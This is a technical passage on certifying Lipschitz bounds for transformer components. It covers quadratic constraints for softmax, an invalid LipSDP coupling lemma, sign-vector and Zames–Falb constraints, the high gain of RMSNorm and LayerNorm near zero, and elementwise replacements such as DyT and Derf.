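Suppose that each token $i$ has its own weight $t_i > 0$. The weighted softmax constraint would be $\sum_i t_i\,\Delta p_i(\Delta s_i - 2\Delta p_i) \ge 0$, which requires at the very least that $\sum_i t_i\,\Delta p_i\,\Delta s_i \ge 0$. For two tokens the Jacobian is

$$J = a\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad a = p_1p_2 .$$

For small changes $\Delta p = J\Delta s$. With $T$ for the diagonal matrix of the weights, twice the weighted sum is a quadratic form in $\Delta s$ with the matrix

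$$TJ + JT = a\begin{bmatrix} 2t_1 & -(t_1+t_2) \\ -(t_1+t_2) & 2t_2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \det(TJ+JT) = -a^2(t_1-t_2)^2 .$$

A negative determinant means one negative eigenvalue, so unless $t_1 = t_2$, some change in the logits violates the constraint. For example, let $t_1 = 1$ and $t_2 = 2$, and move the logits from $(0,0)$ to $(3,2)$. Softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, which is now 1, so the attention weights change by $(0.231, -0.231)$. The weighted sum is $0.693 - 0.924 = -0.231$.

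A full matrix $T$ does not help either. Suppose $\Delta p^\top T\Delta s \ge 0$ for all pairs of inputs. When tokens $i$ and $j$ hold nearly all the weight, a small $\Delta p$ is proportional to $(\Delta s_i - \Delta s_j)(e_i - e_j)$, where $e_i$ is the $i$-th unit vector. The inequality then requires a product of two linear functions of $\Delta s$ to be nonnegative, which is possible only if one is a nonnegative multiple of the other. Hence $(e_i - e_j)^\top T = \lambda_{ij}(e_i - e_j)^\top$, and comparing three tokens at a time shows that all the $\lambda_{ij}$ are equal. This leaves $T = \lambda I + \mathbf{1}w^\top$ for some vector $w$. The term with $w$ contributes nothing, because the entries of $\Delta p$ sum to zero. Constraints of this form therefore have one free parameter per softmax row, $\lambda$, as did those of Fazlyab and colleagues in 2019.

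Part of the resulting loss comes from a real increase in the Lipschitz constant. The diagonal matrices with entries $(10, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ around a $\tanh$ layer gave a constant of 1. Replacing $\tanh$ with a two-token softmax raises the true constant to 25, because changing the first logit now also changes the second softmax weight.

In other cases the bound is loose. One example is an attention row over $n$ tokens whose values, collected in a vector $c$, are fixed at $+1$ for half of the tokens and $-1$ for the other half. The output $c^\top p$ has Lipschitz constant $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ with respect to the logits for every $n$, but the basic softmax constraint gives a bound of $\sqrt n/2$, which is 32 for 4,096 tokens. If the logits of the $+1$ tokens rise by 1 and the others fall by 1, that constraint allows 2,048 weights to rise by 0.5 each, even though all the weights sum to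 1. Subtracting the mean does not tighten the bound, because $c$ already has mean zero.

### A coupling that was not valid

One way to tighten a certificate is to add multipliers that couple coordinates, and the best-known attempt shows how this can go wrong. LipSDP-Network adds terms $\lambda_{ij}(e_i - e_j)(e_i - e_j)^\top$ to $T$ for pairs of hidden units. The incorrect lemma behind it can produce badly wrong bounds, as Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed with a network of two hidden units:

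$$f(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1) - 0.5 .$$

On $[-\pi/2, \pi/2]$ this function stays within 0.085 of the cosine, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Yet the coupled version of LipSDP certifies any positive Lipschitz bound, however small. Both hidden units receive the same change in input, so the coupling term forces their outputs to change by the same amount. The network outputs the difference between the two units, which could not change under this constraint.

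The error is in the step from one input to two. Fazlyab and colleagues first prove the coupled inequality for the inputs and outputs of a single pass through the layer. This is correct because two units with the same activation $\varphi$ evaluate one function at two points. To extend the inequality to changes, they replace $\varphi$ with the shifted function $\delta \mapsto \varphi(z+\delta) - \varphi(z)$, which has the same slope limits. But $z$ is each unit's own starting point, so two units that start at different points have different shifted functions and no longer share one function.

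The coupling remains useful within a single pass. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) compares the coupled multipliers with other classes for ReLU. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard larger class, the doubly hyperdominant matrices, whose off-diagonal entries are at most zero and whose row and column sums are nonnegative.

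Vahedi Noori and colleagues also found every incremental quadratic constraint that a ReLU layer satisfies. They had first conjectured that diagonal multipliers might give all of them, but a network with three hidden units was a counterexample. For that network, diagonal multipliers gave a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528, and the complete set gave 1.1817. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the new bound is tight to the digits shown.

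Valid couplings between changes therefore exist, but finding the best one takes a lot of computation. The complete set for $n$ units involves $4^n$ conditions, each requiring a matrix to be copositive, meaning that its quadratic form is nonnegative on all vectors without negative entries. Testing even one matrix for copositivity is co-NP-complete, so the researchers used a stricter condition that a semidefinite solver can handle. For three units, the computation took 3.6 seconds instead of 0.3, and twenty units would need about a trillion conditions.

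### Equalities for sorting activations

For activations that sort their inputs, a single equality recovers most of what the slope constraints miss. GroupSort divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts each group, and MaxMin is the case with groups of two. LipSDP does not apply directly, because sorting is not an elementwise operation. One can rewrite MaxMin with ReLUs:

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \min(x_1,x_2) = x_2 - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) .$$

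For this version LipSDP gives the bound $\sqrt2$ mentioned earlier instead of 1, because the slope constraints treat the two ReLUs as independent. If $x_1$ rises by 1 and $x_2$ stays the same, the constraints allow the first ReLU to rise by 1 and the second to fall by 1. Both outputs then rise by 1, a change of length $\sqrt2$. Sorting cannot do this because it preserves the sum of the two numbers, which rises by only 1.

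In their 2024 paper, Pauli and colleagues add this fact to the constraint. For a single group with input change $\Delta x$ and output change $\Delta\phi$, the main part of their constraint is

$$\lambda\big(\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta\phi\|^2\big) + \gamma\big((\mathbf{1}^\top\Delta x)^2 - (\mathbf{1}^\top\Delta\phi)^2\big) \ge 0 .$$

The term with $\lambda \ge 0$ expresses that sorting has Lipschitz constant 1. The term with $\gamma$ is always zero for sorting, so $\gamma$ can have either sign. This term still helps because the solver considers all pairs $(\Delta x, \Delta\phi)$, including those that violate the equality, and the term can penalize them. Two further multipliers use the product of the two sums, but setting them to zero did not change the bounds in the researchers' tests.

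They tested the method on MaxMin networks that classify handwritten digits. The table shows bounds on the Lipschitz constant, next to the largest gradient norm among 200,000 random inputs, which is a lower limit on the true value:

| Layers, units per layer | Largest sampled gradient | With sum preservation | MaxMin rewritten with ReLUs | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 32 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 42.5 |
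| 5, 64 | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
| 8, 64 | 258 | 722 | 1,684 | 1,241 |
| 18, 64 | 524 | 22,842 | no result | 84,384 |

In the five- and eight-layer networks, the ReLU version gives a looser bound than the plain product of norms, so the poor description of the activation loosened the bound more than the semidefinite program tightened it. The sum-preserving constraint gives the lowest bound in every row, but at 18 layers that bound is still more than 40 times the largest sampled gradient, and sampling does not show how much of the gap is due to looseness in the bound.

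The same idea covers the Householder activation, which reflects inputs on one side of a plane through the origin and leaves the others unchanged. It preserves the part of the input parallel to the plane. Vahedi Noori and colleagues show that two semidefinite conditions, with no copositivity tests, describe the complete set of constraints on a single input for one Householder group, and hence for MaxMin.

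Softmax satisfies a similar equality, $\mathbf{1}^\top\Delta p = 0$. Multiplying it by any linear function of $\Delta s$ and $\Delta p$ gives another equality, which can be added to the constraint with either sign. Replacing $I$ with the mean-subtracting matrix $\Pi$ in the softmax constraint is one such addition. But the equality alone does not rule out the spurious change in the weights in the example with values $\pm1$, because that change already sums to zero.

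### Sign-vector constraints for softmax

What the example violates is a limit on the total change in the weights. Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*, use the fact that log-sum-exp is 1-smooth in the maximum norm:

$$\|\Delta p\|_1 \le \|\Delta s\|_\infty .$$

If no logit changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the absolute changes in all the weights add up to at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the number of tokens. For a convex function, this smoothness is equivalent to

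$$F(s) - F(s') - p'^\top(s - s') \ge \tfrac12\|p - p'\|_1^2 \quad \text{for all } s, s',$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the weights at $s$ and $s'$. Adding the same inequality with $s$ and $s'$ exchanged cancels the values of $F$ and leaves $\Delta p^\top\Delta s \ge \|\Delta p\|_1^2$. The right side is not a quadratic form, but $\|\Delta p\|_1$ is the largest value of $\sigma^\top\Delta p$ over all sign vectors $\sigma$, the vectors with entries $\pm1$. Hence

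$$\Delta p^\top\Delta s \ge (\sigma^\top\Delta p)^2 \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \{-1, 1\}^n ,$$

and each of these inequalities is an incremental quadratic constraint.

The variance formula for the softmax Jacobian confirms the result independently. Write $\Delta p = \bar J\Delta s$, where $\bar J$ is the average Jacobian between the two inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$(\sigma^\top\bar J\Delta s)^2 \le (\sigma^\top\bar J\sigma)(\Delta s^\top\bar J\Delta s) .$$

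The first factor on the right is an average of variances of numbers between $-1$ and 1, so it is at most 1. The other factor is $\Delta p^\top\Delta s$.

For two tokens, $\sigma = (1,-1)$ gives the basic constraint $\Delta p^\top\Delta s \ge 2\|\Delta p\|^2$. With four tokens, the constraint from a sign vector can be tighter. Suppose the logits go from $(-0.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$. Each weight changes by 0.231, so $\Delta p^\top\Delta s = 0.92$. The sign vector $(1,1,-1,-1)$ gives a lower bound of 0.85, while the basic constraint gives 0.43.

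The basic constraint is still worth keeping because a solver has to fix one set of constraint weights for all $\Delta p$, so it cannot choose the best sign vector for each one. If it could, the sign-vector constraints would do at least as well as the basic one, because $\|\Delta p\|_1^2 \ge 2\|\Delta p\|^2$ when the entries of $\Delta p$ sum to zero.

The example with values $\pm1$ needs one constraint of each kind. Its value vector $c$ is itself a sign vector. Adding the constraint for $\sigma = c$ to the basic one gives

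$$(c^\top\Delta p)^2 + 2\|\Delta p\|^2 \le 2\,\Delta p^\top\Delta s \le 2\|\Delta p\|^2 + \tfrac12\|\Delta s\|^2 ,$$

where the inequality on the right holds for any two vectors. Therefore $|c^\top\Delta p| \le \|\Delta s\|/\sqrt2$. This is the exact constant, and for 4,096 tokens it is 45 times smaller than the bound of 32 from the basic constraint alone.

With values other than $\pm1$, it is less obvious which sign vectors to use, and there are many. Opposite sign vectors give the same constraint and the all-ones vector gives nothing, which leaves $2^{n-1} - 1$ constraints, or 524,287 for 20 tokens. A matrix can replace the list. For a positive semidefinite matrix $N$,

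$$\Delta p^\top\Delta s \ge \Delta p^\top N\,\Delta p$$

holds for all pairs of inputs exactly when $N_{ii} + N_{jj} - 2N_{ij} \le 4$ for every pair of tokens. To see this, write $N = G^\top G$ and let $g_i$ be the $i$-th column of $G$. The condition says that no two of these columns are more than 2 apart. Along any direction, their coordinates then lie in an interval of length at most 2 and have variance at most 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument works as before. Conversely, if some pair violates the condition, the constraint fails when those two tokens share nearly all the weight equally. Both $2I$ and every $\sigma\sigma^\top$ satisfy the condition, so this family contains the basic constraint and all the sign-vector constraints.

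For 20 tokens, the solver now has 210 matrix entries to choose and 190 inequalities to check. For 4,096 tokens there are 8.4 million entries, far too many for a standard solver. With fixed values, however, no search is necessary. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the values $v_j$, and let $D$ be the largest distance between two of them. Choosing $N = 4V^\top V/D^2$ and adding the basic constraint gives

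$$\|V\Delta p\| \le \frac{D}{2\sqrt2}\,\|\Delta s\| .$$

This bound is sharp and never worse than $\tfrac12\|V\|\,\|\Delta s\|$, the bound from the basic constraint. It covers only the path through the logits, but in a transformer the values also change with the input.

### Zames–Falb multipliers and repeated softmax

All the constraints so far compare two inputs. Because softmax is the gradient of a convex function, it also satisfies inequalities on longer sequences of inputs. Take logits $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_m$ with weights $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_m$, and return to the start by setting $s_{m+1} = s_0$. A convex function lies above its tangents, so $F(s_{k+1}) \ge F(s_k) + p_k^\top(s_{k+1} - s_k)$. Adding these inequalities around the cycle cancels the values of $F$ and leaves

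$$\sum_{k=0}^m p_k^\top(s_k - s_{k+1}) \ge 0 .$$

This property is called cyclic monotonicity. By a theorem of Rockafellar, only gradients of convex functions (or subgradients, where the function has kinks) have it. *Input-Output Stability of Barrier-Based Model Predictive Control* (Petsagkourakis, Heath and colleagues, 2019) uses this theorem. The map that rotates a vector in the plane by 90 degrees and halves it passes the test for two points, where the sum is zero. But on the cycle $(1,0), (0,1), (-1,0), (0,-1)$ the sum is $-2$, so the map is not the gradient of a convex function.

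In a feedback loop, the points can be the logits of one softmax at different times. Suppose the loop rests at logits $s^*$ with weights $p^*$, and write $x_t = s_t - s^*$ and $g_t = p_t - p^*$. For signals that die out, comparing each time step with the one $\tau$ steps earlier gives

$$\sum_t g_t^\top x_t \ge \sum_t g_t^\top x_{t-\tau} \quad \text{for every } \tau .$$

Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, derives the scalar, continuous-time version in the same way. To use many delays at once, choose numbers $h_\tau \ge 0$ for $\tau \ne 0$ that add up to at most 1. Then

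$$\sum_t g_t^\top\Big(y_t - \sum_\tau h_\tau\,y_{t-\tau}\Big) \ge 0, \qquad y_t = x_t - 2g_t .$$

Subtracting $2g_t$ accounts for the slope limit of $1/2$. If all $h_\tau$ are zero, the constraint is the basic softmax constraint around the resting point, summed over time. Otherwise it uses a Zames–Falb multiplier, the type used to prove stability for every gain in Megretski and Rantzer's saturation example. A drift common to all logits does not affect the constraint, because the entries of $g_t$ sum to zero.

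Safonov and Kulkarni, and Heath and Wills, extended these multipliers from scalar functions to vector functions that are gradients of convex functions. Petsagkourakis and colleagues replaced that condition with cyclic monotonicity, which is easier to check for a controller that has no explicit formula. They also note that the multiplier for a vector function without special structure should be a scalar multiplier times the identity matrix. For softmax, this means one set of delays $h_\tau$ for the whole row, just as the static constraint has one weight per row.

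The numbers $h_\tau$ must also be nonnegative unless the function is odd, meaning that changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output (Carrasco, Heath and colleagues, 2018, *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers*). Softmax around equal logits is odd for two tokens but not for three. With three tokens, raising one logit far enough increases its weight from $1/3$ to nearly 1, while lowering it by the same amount only reduces the weight to nearly 0.

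Carrasco and colleagues search over a finite number of delays, which turns the problem into a linear matrix inequality. A richer class of multipliers is unlikely for scalar functions, because in discrete time the Zames–Falb conditions are necessary and sufficient for a multiplier to preserve the positivity of every monotone function. In *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators*, Khong and Su (2020) say it is an open question whether a failed search implies that some monotone function makes the loop unstable.

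A transformer contains many copies of softmax, and cyclic monotonicity can also link these copies within one pass. For two rows $a$ and $b$ of equal length,

$$(p_a - p_b)^\top(s_a - s_b) \ge 2\|p_a - p_b\|^2 ,$$

since both rows apply the same function. For more rows, one can combine such inequalities through a doubly hyperdominant matrix with one row and one column per copy. The copies could belong to different heads, different tokens or different time steps.

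Three restrictions limit how useful this is for language models. The first is that using it for Lipschitz certificates would repeat the mistake in the LipSDP lemma. Suppose row $a$ goes from logits $(5,0)$ to $(7,0)$ and row $b$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$. The first logit changes by 1 more in row $a$ than in row $b$, but the first weight changes by 0.006 in row $a$ and by 0.231 in row $b$. The product of the two differences is negative, so the inequality that holds between rows does not hold between their changes. Delayed copies of one row have the same problem. Repeated and Zames–Falb multipliers can therefore certify that a loop returns to a fixed resting point, but not that any two trajectories approach each other.

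If two attention heads have different attention weights at equilibrium, centering each head at its own equilibrium produces two different functions. Their uncentered inequality still holds, but using it adds constant and linear terms to the certificate.

The remaining obstacle is that rows can differ in length. In a text generator, the row for position $i$ has $i$ logits, so rows at different positions are different functions. Padding the shorter row with logits of minus infinity does not solve this, because a cycle that visits both rows has to step from the longer to the shorter one, and on that step the tangent inequality reduces to $F \ge -\infty$. Rows do have equal length across heads at the same position, and across successive steps of an attention layer that reads a fixed number of recent tokens.

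## Layer normalization and RMSNorm near the origin

Softmax has a gain of at most 1/2 for all logits. RMSNorm and LayerNorm also satisfy a quadratic constraint for all inputs, but with a much larger constant, because these layers can amplify tokens near the zero vector by a factor of several hundred.

### How much RMSNorm amplifies a token

Take one token $x$ and call the denominator $r$, so that $u = x/r$ with $r = \sqrt{\|x\|^2/d + \epsilon}$. A change in $x$ also changes $r$, whose gradient is $x/(dr)$. The Jacobian is therefore

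$$J = \frac1r\Big(I - \frac{x\,x^\top}{d\,r^2}\Big).$$

This matrix is symmetric. It multiplies any change perpendicular to $x$ by $1/r$. Since $\|x\|^2/d = r^2 - \epsilon$, it multiplies a change along $x$ by $\epsilon/r^3$. This is at most $1/r$, so the gain at $x$ is $1/r$.

For a token with root mean square 1, the gain is about 1, and lengthening the token hardly changes the output. At root mean square 0.1, the gain is about 10. At the origin it reaches its maximum, $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, which is 316 for $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and 1,000 for $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. The region of extreme gain is small. For $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the gain falls to half its maximum at a root mean square of 0.0055.

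Without $\epsilon$, the map is discontinuous at the origin. Two tokens on opposite sides of the origin produce outputs $2\sqrt d$ apart, or 181 for a width of 8,192, no matter how close together the tokens are, so no constraint with a finite gain can hold.

Papers disagree on whether LayerNorm is Lipschitz because some leave out $\epsilon$. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, omit it and conclude that LayerNorm is not Lipschitz, because its Jacobian grows without limit as the token's standard deviation goes to zero. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, include $\epsilon$ and prove that LayerNorm is Lipschitz. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) also derives the Jacobian without $\epsilon$, which is a good approximation for tokens of ordinary size but gives no global bound.

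### The constraint and its sharper form

RMSNorm, before its learned scale, is the gradient of the convex function

$$\Phi(x) = d\,\sqrt{\tfrac1d\|x\|^2 + \epsilon}\,.$$

The eigenvalues of $J$ lie between 0 and $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, so RMSNorm is slope-restricted on $[0, 1/\sqrt\epsilon]$ in the vector sense. As with softmax, this gives the incremental constraint $\Delta u^\top\Delta x \ge \sqrt\epsilon\,\|\Delta u\|^2$.

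A direct calculation gives a sharper result. Let $x'$ be a second token with denominator $r'$ and output $u'$. Writing $x = ru$ and $x' = r'u'$ and expanding the product gives

$$\Delta u^\top \Delta x = \frac{r + r'}{2}\,\|\Delta u\|^2 + \frac{r - r'}{2}\,\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u'\|^2\big).$$

Because $\|u\|^2 = d\,(1 - \epsilon/r^2)$ grows with $r$, the last term is never negative. Hence

$$\Delta u^\top \Delta x \ge \frac{r + r'}{2}\,\|\Delta u\|^2, \qquad \|\Delta u\| \le \frac{2}{r + r'}\,\|\Delta x\| .$$

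Both denominators are at least $\sqrt\epsilon$, so the global constraint follows as the worst case.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the token's coordinates and then applies RMSNorm. With $P = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/d$ as the centering matrix, LayerNorm is the gradient of $\Phi(Px)$. The same inequalities hold, with $r$ computed from the variance instead of the mean square. The worst-case gain of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ now occurs at every token whose coordinates are all equal, even if they all equal 1,000, rather than only at the origin.

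In *Energy Transformer*, Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023) use this convex function to prove that their recurrent transformer block never increases a certain energy. Their LayerNorm scales all coordinates by a single learned factor. Most models learn a separate factor for each coordinate, so the Jacobian is no longer symmetric and the layer is not a gradient. Folding these factors into the next weight matrix makes the layer a gradient again, and a learned shift cancels when two outputs are subtracted.

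Like a softmax row, a normalized token allows only one free weight. For a very long token with direction $v$, $Jv$ is almost zero. For $\Delta u^\top T\Delta x \ge 0$ to hold for all pairs of inputs, $JT + T^\top J$ must have no negative eigenvalues in the limit. Its quadratic form is zero at $v$, so it must map $v$ to zero, which requires $Tv$ to be a multiple of $v$. This holds for every direction $v$, so $T$ is a multiple of the identity.

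The published bounds for LayerNorm differ mainly in the norm. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, gives $\max|\gamma|/\sqrt\epsilon$ in the Euclidean norm, where $\gamma$ is the vector of learned factors. The bound of Kim and colleagues uses the largest absolute coordinate as its norm:

$$\frac{\max|\gamma|}{\sqrt\epsilon}\cdot\frac{d^2 - 2}{d} .$$

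At width 512 the second factor is 512. Converting the Euclidean bound to this norm multiplies it by at most $\sqrt d$, which is about 22.6 here, so their bound is at least 22 times too large.

Kim and colleagues call their bound loose and conjecture a worst case that would bring the second factor below 4 at every width. The quantity to maximize over centered tokens is the largest absolute coordinate times the sum of absolute coordinates, divided by the sum of squares. They expect the maximum when one coordinate stands out and the others are equal, which gives 1.8 for ten coordinates. The conjecture is false, because one coordinate of 1, three of $1/3$ and six of $-1/3$ give 2. For large widths, the true constant in this norm grows roughly with $\sqrt d$.

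### Keeping tokens away from zero

If both tokens have a root mean square of at least $a$, the gain between them is at most $1/\sqrt{a^2 + \epsilon}$. This follows from the sharper inequality, which depends only on the two tokens. The Jacobian alone does not prove it, because the straight line between two long tokens can pass through the origin.

A certificate around one given input needs no lower bound on the perturbed token's root mean square. Running the model on the given input yields the root mean square $r$ of every token at every layer, and the gain from there to any other token is at most $2/(r + \sqrt\epsilon)$. This limit is just under 2 for a token with root mean square 1. A perturbation that moves the token slightly past the origin comes close to the limit, because it reverses the output while moving the input only a little more than the token's length.

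A certificate for all inputs needs a proven positive floor on the centered token norm. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) assumes such a floor, since its bound on the LayerNorm Jacobian divides by the smallest centered token norm. The bound also includes a term that grows with the size of the whole input, which is unnecessary for the Jacobian because LayerNorm treats each token separately and its gain only falls as a token's centered norm grows.

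A lower bound on the norm of the residual stream is easy to establish at the embeddings but hard to maintain through the layers. The vocabulary is finite, so one can compute the norm of every embedding and take the smallest. Each block then adds its corrections. With one head and the learned factors folded into the weights, attention's correction has a root mean square of at most $\|W_O\|\,\|W_V\|$, because normalization limits the size of the values that the head averages. In the worst case, the correction points opposite to the token's vector and reduces the lower bound by that amount. If the lower bound starts at 1 and the stream passes through 48 residual steps, the bounds on the corrections must average less than about 0.02 for it to stay positive. Standard training does not enforce this.

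Reserving one coordinate of the residual stream for a fixed nonzero number that no layer may change guarantees a minimum token norm. The $\epsilon$ term already has this effect, since $\|x\|^2/d + \epsilon$ is equivalent to adding a constant coordinate of size $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$ to the token. Raising $\epsilon$ is therefore the simplest way to reduce the worst gain, which is 10 at $\epsilon = 0.01$. This value of $\epsilon$ shrinks the output by only 0.5% for a token with root mean square 1, but by 29% for one at 0.1, so the size of this effect depends on how large the activations are.

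In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the inputs of normalization layers in trained image and speech models. About 99% of the values were in the range where the layers act almost linearly, but in a Vision Transformer some were above 50 or below −50. Deeper layers tended to have inputs with a larger standard deviation, which suggests a lower gain there. These measurements pool many tokens and do not give the smallest token norm, and they come from models quite unlike current language models. Even a minimum measured in a language model would only indicate which values of $\epsilon$ are tolerable. It would not be a guaranteed lower bound, since unseen text could contain a token with a smaller norm.

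### What attention gains and what normalization costs

Normalization has a high gain near zero, but it limits the size of attention's inputs. Emadi shows that even after LayerNorm applies its learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, the root mean square of the output is at most $\max|\gamma| + \max|\beta|$. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that attention's inputs therefore stay in a ball whose radius depends only on the normalization layer's parameters, and dot-product attention has a finite gain on such a ball.

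Kim and colleagues considered bounding the inputs of attention instead of changing attention itself, but they worried that each layer would have its own bounded set, depending on the weights before it. Passing the inputs through a sigmoid would put them all in the same set, but saturated sigmoids produce vanishing gradients. Normalization also puts the inputs in a common set, and a long token can still change direction without saturating.

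The cost enters when we multiply gains. With the learned factors folded into the attention weights, Castin and colleagues treat RMSNorm as a projection onto the unit sphere. They propose to bound the projection and attention together by using their attention bound for inputs of length 1. This covers attention on the sphere but omits the gain of the projection, which is unlimited near the origin when $\epsilon$ is zero. Emadi includes this factor and bounds the Lipschitz constant of a pre-normalized block by

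$$(1 + L_N L_A)(1 + L_N L_F),$$

with $L_N$, $L_A$ and $L_F$ for the constants of normalization, attention and the feed-forward part. If attention and the feed-forward part each have constant 1 and $L_N = 316$, the bound is about 100,000 for one block and $10^{120}$ for 24 blocks. With $L_N = 1$ it would be the $2^{48}$ computed earlier for a stack of this depth. An input would have to bring tokens close to zero at all 48 normalizations to justify the difference, but the product of gains cannot exclude this.

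### Removing the division

Qi and colleagues avoid the problem with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation:

$$\text{CenterNorm}(x) = \frac{d}{d-1}\Big(I - \frac1d\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big)x ,$$

followed by the usual learned scale and shift. Before those, it is a fixed linear map with Lipschitz constant $d/(d-1)$, or 1.001 at width 1,024. They add the factor $d/(d-1)$ to offset the contraction that centering causes, and without it the constant would be exactly 1.

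But CenterNorm does not limit the size of its output. Qi and colleagues combine it with a form of attention that normalizes queries, keys and values. Their bound for that attention contains the factor $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, so the high gain has moved from the normalization layer to the attention layer.

A linear replacement alone also seems unstable in training. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the normalization layers of a Vision Transformer with multiplication by a learned number, accuracy on ImageNet reached 61.0% before training diverged.

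### Elementwise replacements

The replacement that Zhu and colleagues propose is Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which applies the same scalar function to every coordinate:

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta ,$$

with a single learned number $\alpha$ per layer. For certification, this is a return to ordinary slope restrictions. Each coordinate has slopes in $[0, \alpha]$ before the factor $\gamma$, so LipSDP applies and can weight every coordinate separately. The output of the tanh is also shorter than $\sqrt d$, the same limit as for RMSNorm, so attention keeps its bounded input.

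DyT's worst gain is much lower. Training starts with $\gamma = 1$ and, outside language models, $\alpha = 0.5$. With these values, the bound for the 24 blocks above drops from $10^{120}$ to about 280 million. For language models, the best starting values of $\alpha$ depended on width. They were 0.8 before attention and 0.2 elsewhere for Meta's LLaMA 7B, and 0.2 and 0.05 for LLaMA 70B. In the image models that Zhu and colleagues examined, $\alpha$ stayed close to the inverse of the activations' standard deviation during training. DyT therefore amplifies small tokens about as much as normalization amplifies tokens of typical size.

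Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better scalar function and settled on Derf, which replaces the tanh with the error function $\text{erf}(\alpha x + s)$, where $s$ is a learned shift. Its steepest slope is $2\alpha/\sqrt\pi$, or $1.13\alpha$, so the constraint is almost as tight. The table combines results from the two papers:

| Model and measure | Normalization | DyT | Derf |
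|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| DiT-XL, image generation error (FID, lower is better) | 19.94 | 20.83 | 18.92 |
| GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, validation loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| LLaMA 7B, training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 | not tested |
| LLaMA 70B, training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 | not tested |

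The LLaMA models were trained on 200 billion tokens, and their average scores on 15 language tasks were the same with RMSNorm and DyT at all four sizes tested. This is good evidence that a language model can do without normalization, though 200 billion tokens is a short run for a model with 70 billion parameters. To use DyT, Zhu and colleagues also had to tune the starting values of $\alpha$ and add a learned factor after the embedding layer.

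Normalized models still fit their training data slightly better. Chen and colleagues computed the training loss of ten models after training, and normalization had the lowest loss in every case. For GPT-2, the loss was 2.948 with normalization, 2.970 with Derf and 2.982 with DyT. They attribute Derf's good test results to better generalization, since the scalar function cannot adapt to the statistics of each token.

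Their search also shows that a normalization function can be bounded and increasing, as a certificate needs, and still train well. Clipping two slowly growing functions to a bounded range raised ViT-Base accuracy from 82.2% to as much as 82.4%, while training failed with the unclipped linear function. Increasing functions did better than ones that rise and fall, with erf without the shift reaching 82.6% and the sine 81.6%. A bounded function limits the size of the inputs to attention, and an increasing one avoids the negative slopes that loosen the constraint for SiLU.

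Elementwise functions can also imitate normalization more closely. In RMSNorm, each coordinate's output depends on the other coordinates only through their sum of squares. Holding that sum fixed gives $x_k/\sqrt{x_k^2 + c}$, up to a constant factor. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives such a function, DyISRU, and finds that it treats outliers more like normalization than DyT does. The closer resemblance may not help in practice. In the search by Chen and colleagues, a function of this form reached 82.3% on ViT-Base, the same as LayerNorm and below tanh and erf.

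*SCALAR* (2025), an interpretability study of small language models, uses DyT to make a model easier to analyze. Because DyT acts elementwise, the study could compute the Jacobian of the feed-forward part and the DyT layer together. This would also help with a Lipschitz certificate, but the certificate would have to use the trained values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. DyT doesn't limit either value, so a model meant for certification would need a cap on their product during training.

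## Products of signals in attention and gated units

Softmax and normalization satisfy useful quadratic constraints for all inputs, but a product of two signals does not. A transformer block multiplies queries by keys, attention weights by values and, in its feed-forward part, gates by signals.

### Why no global constraint bounds a product

Let $z = xy$ for two numbers $x$ and $y$. A quadratic constraint on the three has the form

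$$a x^2 + 2bxy + c y^2 + 2z(dx + ey) - m z^2 \ge 0 .$$

A quadratic constraint on the product $z = xy$ can imply a finite gain only if the coefficient $m$ in its last term, $-mz^2$, is positive. Otherwise, the triple $x = y = 0$, $z = 1$ satisfies the inequality, so the constraint allows a nonzero output with zero input. But no valid constraint has positive $m$. If $x = y = t$, then $z = t^2$ and the last term is $-mt^4$, while the others grow no faster than $t^3$, so the inequality fails for large $t$. Combining several constraints does not imply a finite gain either, because every valid one allows the triple $(0, 0, 1)$.

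The valid constraints exclude no triples. For example, $(1, 1, 5)$ does not have the form $(x, y, xy)$, but five times it, $(5, 5, 25)$, does. Scaling a triple by 5 multiplies the left side of the constraint by 25 and leaves its sign unchanged, so an inequality that holds for $(5, 5, 25)$ also holds for $(1, 1, 5)$. The same argument, with a suitable scale factor, applies to every triple with nonzero entries, and continuity extends it to triples with zero entries.

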